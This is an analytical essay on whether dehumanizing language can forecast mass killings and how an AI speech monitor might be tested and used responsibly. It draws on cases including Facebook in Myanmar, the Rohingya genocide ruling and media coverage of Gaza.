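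News events cause sudden jumps in hateful language. ISD recorded a spike in anti-LGBTQ+ hate, mostly against trans people, the day after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, because the shooter was transgender. It also found a significant spike in antisemitic hate and violent rhetoric on the day of an Islamic State-inspired mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. The hostility was real, but it may have come from people who already held these views and now had an occasion to express them. A monitor could compare each spike with those after similar events and watch how quickly it fades, since a lasting spike would be more worrying than a tall one.

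Replacing the measuring tool can also change a trend, as happens when a newer language model rates the same comments as less hateful. The museum's forecasts have had the same problem. In 2017 its Early Warning Project began to include killings by non-state groups and to forecast two years ahead instead of one. The project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* warns that published risks for most high-risk countries rose significantly because of changes in method. Mueller and colleagues keep all months comparable by applying each month's updated topic model to the whole period. A language monitor could do the same by keeping the original posts and rescoring them all after every change of model.

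### What a fair test would look like

A measure can have a statistically significant relationship with past violence and still predict future violence poorly. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) explain that significance tests and a close fit to past data are not the best guides to predictive accuracy. Forecasters instead fit a model to one set of data and test it on another.

To test a language signal, a researcher could fit the museum's model to the data available at the end of 1999 and forecast which countries would have a mass killing in 2000 or 2001. The researcher would then add a dehumanization score, make the forecasts again, and repeat both steps for every later year. The test should cover all 168 countries, including the peaceful ones. It should also include a version of the model with news topics and one with a general hostility score, to show whether any improvement comes from dehumanization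 in particular.

Hindsight could bias the test. Recent text includes accounts of the Rwandan genocide, so a language model trained on it may rate a 1993 broadcast as dangerous because it can identify the country. Removing names and dates would not prevent this if the word *inyenzi* stayed in the transcript. To avoid hindsight, Mueller and Rauh re-estimated their topics for each forecast, using only articles published before it. A researcher could train word vectors the same way, though they would be somewhat less accurate.

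Buerger and Benesch (2024) argue in *Dangerous Speech as an Atrocity Early Warning Indicator* that no list of words can identify dangerous speech, because its effect depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances. They would rely on people with local knowledge instead. But those people also know how past conflicts ended, so their judgments can be tested fairly only on events that haven't happened yet.

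Scoring should reward good probabilities as well as correct guesses. One common rule, the log score, gives a forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose the language signal raises a country's risk from 4 to 12 percent. If a mass killing follows, the score improves by ln(0.12 / 0.04), or 1.10. If none follows, it falls by ln(0.96 / 0.88), or 0.087. The signal therefore improves the total score if more than about 7 percent of such countries go on to have a mass killing, so it could be useful under this rule even if most of its alarms were wrong.

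The result would still be hard to interpret because it could be due to chance. Suppose the model with language caught 25 of the 33 mass killings since 1994 instead of 21, because it found five that the original list missed but missed one that the list had caught. If the language signal added no information, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time.

The strictest test is to publish forecasts before the events. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast deaths in armed conflict for July 2024 to June 2025 and had to submit their forecasts before July 2024. The organizers score the entries against simple benchmarks, which are hard to beat. In the previous contest, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change.

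A similar contest for mass killings would have to run for ten years to cover about 20 events. Forecasting smaller attacks on civilians would give an answer sooner, but a signal that predicts attacks with dozens of deaths may not predict which ones grow into mass killings.

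## Could an AI monitor flag escalation responsibly?

People monitored speech for signs of coming violence long before software could do much of the reading, and their methods show what an AI monitor would have to take into account. The best-documented failure, in Myanmar, shows that a correct warning achieves little if nobody acts on it.

### Judging a message by more than its words

Susan Benesch founded the Dangerous Speech Project after noticing that leaders in many countries had used very similar rhetoric before major outbreaks of violence. The project's practical guide tells analysts to examine five things:

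- the message itself, including any coded language
- the audience, which may already fear the target group or have few ties to it
- the context, such as earlier violence, a war or competition for resources
- the speaker, who may or may not have influence over the audience
- the medium, which matters most when it is people's main source of news

An inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are the only elements that dangerous speech always needs, so an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous. The analyst then places the message on a spectrum from harmless to very dangerous.

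Dehumanization is one of five "hallmarks" that the project looks for in a message. The others are claims that the target group is planning an attack (known as "accusation in a mirror"), that it threatens the audience's survival or purity, that it attacks women and girls, and that members of the audience's own group who sympathize with it are traitors. Every example of dangerous speech in the project's collection had at least one hallmark, but a hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous. "The northerners are rats" is far more dangerous from a governor on the only radio station in a district where northerners and southerners fought last year than from a teenager on a gaming forum. A classifier given only the sentence would score both the same.

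The guide also points out that dangerous speech is easiest to recognize just before violence, when it often openly calls for killing. Months or years earlier, it tends to be ambiguous. A monitor will therefore probably be most accurate when the least time remains to act.

Umati, a project in Kenya that began before the election of March 2013, applied Benesch's criteria. Its staff, who read several Kenyan languages, went through blogs, forums and Facebook pages by hand and graded what they found. They passed urgent cases to Uchaguzi, a platform that citizens used to report trouble during the election. Kenya avoided killing on the scale of 2007–08, when more than 1,000 people died after a disputed vote, but nobody can say how much Umati helped.

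### What Facebook knew about Myanmar

In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's army carried out "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and about 700,000 fled. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that no state had ever lost such a case before. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

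Facebook was the only website many people in Myanmar used. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that the company had been warned about hate speech there since November 2013, when the filmmaker Aela Callan met one of its vice presidents in California. He put her in touch with other staff, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler gave Facebook specific examples, including a page whose title promised genocide against Muslims, which the company removed. In 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk at headquarters "to sound the alarm". Myanmar's government also complained after false rumors on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay in July 2014.

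Facebook could hardly read what its users in Myanmar were writing. It had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users there. Its software also had trouble with the way many screens displayed Burmese fonts. Reuters found a post urging people to kill every Rohingya they saw, which Facebook's translation tool rendered as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech.

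In 2018 Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, which consulted about 60 people affected by the platform or knowledgeable about it. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that a minority of users were trying to incite violence through Facebook, and that the relationship between posts and violence was not fully understood. According to company figures repeated in the assessment, the share of removed hate speech in Myanmar that Facebook's own systems had found rose from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2018.

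Those percentages cover only the hate speech that Facebook removed, so they do not show what share of all hate speech its systems caught. If Facebook removed 100 hate speech posts, 52 of which its systems had found, while 900 others stayed online, the systems would have caught 5.2 percent of the total.

### Detection or response?

The problem with the posts that activists reported was Facebook's response, not detection. UN investigators reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor. Commenters demanded his death and called Muslims dogs. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times* (2018) quotes the investigators' account. Facebook answered four reports by saying that the post broke no rule, and did not answer an email. It removed the post weeks later, after the investigators turned to a contact inside the company. Months afterward, they still found at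 least 16 copies. The man received several death threats. Euronews (2018) reported that the investigators called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective".

A covert military network is a better example of a detection failure. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) examined the content of 43 Facebook pages that posted between July and December 2017, and the links between them. IIMM concluded that the military had secretly run the network in a "systematic and coordinated" way, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Ordinary readers could not have seen this, but Facebook held the account data. It did not ban the army's commander and remove 52 pages until August 2018, a year after the worst violence began. The crucial information was who was writing, which a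 dehumanization score does not measure.

Removing posts faster might not have stopped the army either, since soldiers could receive orders without Facebook. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) argues that most analyses of the case consider only posts that portray the Rohingya negatively, and so miss other ways Facebook may help cause violence. Governments had also been warned. In 2016, before the larger operation of August 2017, a UN official accused Myanmar of seeking ethnic cleansing. The failure to act on warnings seems to have mattered more than the failure to detect the danger.

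### Testing Facebook again in 2026

Researchers for Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026. They found 232 Facebook posts that, in their judgment, international law would allow or require authorities to restrict. They watched each post for a month, reported those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

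Within the first month, 132 posts disappeared, but nobody outside Facebook can tell whether this was due to its software, other users' reports or the people who posted them. Of the 100 that remained, Facebook removed 3 after the researchers reported them and 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 online. The reported posts had already survived a month, so they were probably harder cases than average, which may partly explain why Facebook removed only 3 percent after the first reports. The researchers excluded the most dangerous posts from the test and reported them immediately, because leaving them online would have put people at risk.

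Of the 232 posts, 14 percent contained dehumanization. Slurs and mockery appeared in 75 percent, and 61 percent portrayed a whole group as criminals or a security threat (a post could fall into several categories). A monitor that detected only dehumanization would have missed most of the posts.

According to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), the kind of hate speech that preceded the 2017 violence is now surging in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live. A monitor should therefore track a target group across borders and in each host country's languages.

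### What software would add, and what could go wrong

The strongest argument for software is that it can read far more than people can. Former reviewers told Reuters that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day. At 1,000 each, the roughly 60 people reviewing Myanmar's content in 2018 could have read 60,000 items a day. If each of the country's 18 million users had written one post or comment a day, the reviewers would have read one in 300. A program could read them all, but it would repeat its mistakes across all of them, including any tendency to be less accurate for some groups than others.

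A monitor would also misjudge posts by victims, who often quote abuse to expose it. Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say* reported that Rohingya activists had complained about Facebook censoring their posts. Similar errors in a monitor would make the group under attack look like a source of hatred.

Software can also cover many languages at once. A current language model would be unlikely to mistranslate a call for murder as a remark about a rainbow, though its understanding of Burmese insults would still need testing. But speakers can hide what they mean. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that coded language binds a group together and lets leaders deny what they meant. If speakers learn that a program flags "cockroach", they can switch to a word that only their followers understand. Measured dehumanization would then fall as speakers took more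 care to hide it.

Civil society groups monitored Myanmar's social media extensively from 2015 to 2020, but after the military coup of February 2021 many closed or changed priorities, and funding fell. An AI monitor could keep running through a coup. So could one run by a government, and governments are often the ones planning the violence. In 2018, BSR already saw signs that a "surveillance state" was returning to Myanmar, including a planned Social Media Monitoring Team in one ministry and activists' accounts of increasingly sophisticated harassment.

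A monitor's categories can help a government that wants to punish its critics. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council proposes a six-point scale of hate speech for early warning. Dehumanization is at level 4 and calls to kill are at level 6, but level 1 is disagreement with a group's ideas or beliefs. Recording disagreement may help researchers see how hostility develops, but it would give an interior ministry that ran the monitor a list of critics. The essay warns against using such monitoring to limit dissent, and the Dangerous Speech Project says that Hungary, India, Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Bahrain have all recently misused hate speech laws to punish journalists, dissenters or minorities.

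Software can keep a dated record of the material it analyzed and the alarms it raised, which would help investigators and let others check its accuracy. But anyone who stole or seized that record could use it to identify thousands of people.

An alarm can also inflame the conflict it describes. Suppose a monitor announces that southerners' language suggests a coming massacre of northerners. Northern extremists could quote the announcement to justify striking first, as in accusation in a mirror, but with a claim that seems to come from a neutral source. Most such alarms would be wrong, because mass killings are so rare. According to research by Beyond Conflict, people who believe that another group sees them as less than human are more likely to dehumanize that group in return, and people often overestimate how much others dehumanize them. Publishing a score could strengthen their belief that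 the other group dehumanizes them.

### Gaza as a test of impartiality

The conflict between Israel and the Palestinians would test a monitor's fairness more severely than most. *Systematically measuring dehumanisation of Palestinians in the media* (van der Veen, 2024), from a team at William & Mary, uses a list of dehumanizing words to study British and Irish press coverage of the conflict since 2010. It compares how often these words appear in coverage of one group with their frequency in a baseline, such as coverage of people in general.

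For example, if a newspaper used 12 listed words per 10,000 in its coverage of northerners, 8 in its coverage of southerners and 7 in its coverage of people in general, the excess over people in general would be 5 for northerners and 1 for southerners. The real study found more dehumanizing language about Palestinians than about Israelis or people in general. STAIR lab's *Dehumanization of Palestinians in the press* (2024) also found that British papers were no worse than Irish ones, which the researchers had not expected, and that tabloids and regional papers used more such language than national broadsheets.

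The lab also found that American media were more likely to describe Palestinians than Israelis as "dying" rather than "being killed". It treats this as denial of agency because the wording makes death seem like something that just happens. The pattern may have causes besides bias. Reporters usually knew how the Israelis killed in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, had died. Deaths in Gaza also include people who died of illness or hunger, and others whose cause of death a reporter could not confirm. Comparing only deaths whose cause the article states would be fairer. The word "dying" also leaves out the killer, which is not what psychologists mean by denying the victim's agency.

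*Media portrayals of the Israel-Hamas war in Gaza*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a broader set of measures, including direct quotation, active language, and pictures of women and children. It uses language models, human coders and computer vision to compare how 28 American and international outlets portrayed Palestinian and Israeli civilians over more than a year. Like the William & Mary work, it concerns foreign audiences, whereas an early warning system would have to measure what Israelis and Palestinians say to their own publics, mostly in Hebrew and Arabic.

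An AI monitor would need to be equally accurate in both sides' languages. Suppose that 2 percent of posts on each side are dehumanizing, and that the monitor catches 80 percent of them in one language and 40 percent in the other. Even with no false alarms, it would report 1.6 percent for one side and 0.8 percent for the other, making the first side look twice as bad.

The rule must also cover different kinds of threat. In October 2023 Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defense minister, said Israel was fighting "human animals". Defenders say he meant Hamas, while critics point out that he was announcing a siege of all of Gaza. Hamas's 1988 charter quotes a religious tradition about Muslims killing Jews, without likening them to animals. A search for animal words alone would miss the charter, and a search for talk of killing alone might miss Gallant's remark. To be impartial, a monitor would have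 to check both sides' statements for both kinds of language.

Some organizations have gone beyond measuring language and concluded that genocide was committed. In *Gaza and the Ten Stages of Genocide*, written for Genocide Watch, Bonde (2026) applies Stanton's model to Gaza and describes how Israel enacted each stage. Bonde cites a UN commission, Amnesty International and the International Association of Genocide Scholars, among others, to support the conclusion that Israel has committed genocide, and also calls the Hamas attacks of October 7 genocidal. Israel denies committing genocide. The International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on South Africa's case against Israel, though Rose (2026), in *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, reported that the Myanmar decision was expected to have repercussions for Israel.

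Bonde's report was published three years into the war, so it is more an account of what happened than a warning. It also starts from the conclusion that genocide occurred, so it cannot show how many other wars would fit the stages equally well. Some details are imprecise. Bonde says that Israel's campaign killed more than 73,000 civilians, but the headline of the cited PBS story gives 73,000 as the Palestinian death toll, which would include fighters. This error does not settle the larger question, but a monitor that made it would lose the trust of the side it most needed to persuade.

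### Warning, removal and proof

The same post can matter to an early warning analyst, a content moderator and a court, but they need different things from it.

| | Early warning | Removing a post | Proving genocidal intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is mass violence becoming more likely? | Does this post cross a legal or platform threshold? | Did those responsible mean to destroy the group? |
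| Evidence | Trends across many posts | One post, with its speaker, context and reach | Original material, with proof of who wrote or ordered it |
| Tolerable error | Many wrong alarms, if the response is cheap | Few, with a right of appeal | Very little |
| Time | Months ahead | Hours after posting | Often years after the event |

To decide which posts should be removed, Human Rights Myanmar used the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations framework. It has six factors: the context, the speaker's influence, the speaker's intent, the content, how widely it spread, and how likely it is to contribute to harm. Two posts with the same words can therefore require different treatment.

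The standard in court is much higher. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice examined hate speech by the army's commander and the military's Facebook network as part of the factual evidence. It then considered anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors from which it might infer intent, alongside discriminatory laws, earlier military operations, forced displacement, sexual violence, the targeting of children and the scale of the attacks. Hate speech takes up 3 of the 48 paragraphs on these factors, but length is a poor guide to importance. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reported that the court saw decades of discrimination and hate speech as having contributed to the genocide. Still, the court did not rely on speech alone. It asked whether an intention to destroy the group was the "only reasonable inference" and considered other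 explanations separately.

Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that even this standard has become too loose, and that the court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. An early warning system can avoid the dispute by forecasting mass killing, as the Early Warning Project does, and leaving intent to the courts.

Removal can also destroy evidence. BSR suggested that Facebook explore a way to preserve removed posts for later use. Facebook preserved data in 2018 and, according to a later update to its statement (Facebook, 2018), has begun giving it to the IIMM. A monitor that keeps only monthly scores would have no such data to give investigators.

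A dated, specific warning can become evidence, because a government that receives one will find it harder to say that it did not know of the danger. Amos reports that, in the court's view, Myanmar had reason to know that genocide was a serious danger and failed to act. Such warnings could push some officials to act and lead others to avoid receiving them.

### What researchers can see in 2026

Outside researchers have too little data to run such a monitor well. Human Rights Myanmar found the posts it studied through keyword searches, platforms' recommendations and referrals from other groups, because platforms publish no figures on harmful content for individual countries. Its sample therefore cannot show how common hate speech is. The group also spent months trying to measure whether algorithms were spreading hatred, but gave up because the data were too unreliable.

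Researchers have lost some access to platform data and gained some. In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a library that they have to apply to use. Since October 2025, researchers approved under the European Union's Digital Services Act can request data that platforms do not publish. But their research has to concern risks within the EU, and the countries at highest risk of mass killing are mostly outside it. A study of Burmese posts in Myanmar, for example, would have trouble qualifying.

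A drop in platform moderation would also raise the number of hateful posts a monitor sees, even if people posted no more of them. According to Human Rights Myanmar, Facebook's own figures show that proactive moderation fell sharply after the company adopted a "more speech, fewer mistakes" policy in 2025.

### Conditions for responsible use

The safest job for an AI monitor is to flag material for qualified people to review. It should not remove posts on its own or tell the public that a massacre is coming. Even in that limited role, it should meet several conditions.

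The monitor's operators should publish its error rates for each language and target group, measured on ordinary posts. Suppose the monitor reads 100,000 posts in one language in a month and flags 2,000, and local reviewers confirm 1,200 of the flags. The reviewers also read 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the 98,000 it did not flag, and find 10 that are dehumanizing. That suggests it missed about 980, so it caught about 1,200 of 2,180, or 55 percent. The uncertainty is wide, from about 40 to 72 percent, because the estimate depends on only ten posts. Repeating the check every month would also reveal new code words in posts the monitor had missed.

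Operators should apply the same test to every side in a conflict. They should set the definitions, thresholds and sources before looking at the results. In a conflict between northerners and southerners, for example, they should publish scores for what northerners' media say about southerners alongside scores for the reverse. Where the tool is less accurate in one language, they should correct for the difference or say that the comparison is not possible.

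Regional experts should confirm an alarm before anyone outside the project sees it. But local knowledge doesn't guarantee fairness. In 2016 the head of a communications firm that Facebook employed in Myanmar for other work cited local journalists who claimed that the Rohingya were exaggerating their suffering. The reviewers should therefore include people from inside and outside the target group, and the project should pay them and record their disagreements. Groups in Myanmar told BSR that Facebook seemed to have outsourced its work to them without giving them the resources to do it.

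The monitor should report totals and keep no files on private individuals. Human Rights Myanmar did not reproduce posts or name accounts, because readers can easily trace even an anonymized screenshot. A hostile army could use one village's score to decide where to look, so the monitor should merge small areas into larger ones. Withholding names conflicts with the need to know who is speaking, since influence is part of what makes speech dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to name only senior officials, party leaders and state media. The monitor should report suspected covert networks to a body such as the IIMM, which has a legal mandate and can protect the evidence. The data should be kept where the governments concerned cannot access it.

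Each alarm needs a named recipient who has agreed in advance what to do with it. Facebook's staff listened to Callan, Schissler and Madden, but the company did not change course in time. Buerger and Benesch suggest that trained civil society groups and embassy staff can connect local knowledge with officials and organizations that have resources. The right recipient depends on the danger. A platform can take down a network of fake pages, local leaders can correct a rumor before a riot, and foreign governments can put pressure on an army. If none of the recipients can act, raising the alarm endangers the monitor's sources for little benefit.

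Someone other than the operators should review the results every year, including the outbreaks that the monitor missed. False alarms are harder to judge than misses, because a warning that prevents the violence it predicted looks like a false alarm. The review should therefore record what each recipient did, so that reviewers can compare alarms that led to action with those that everyone ignored.
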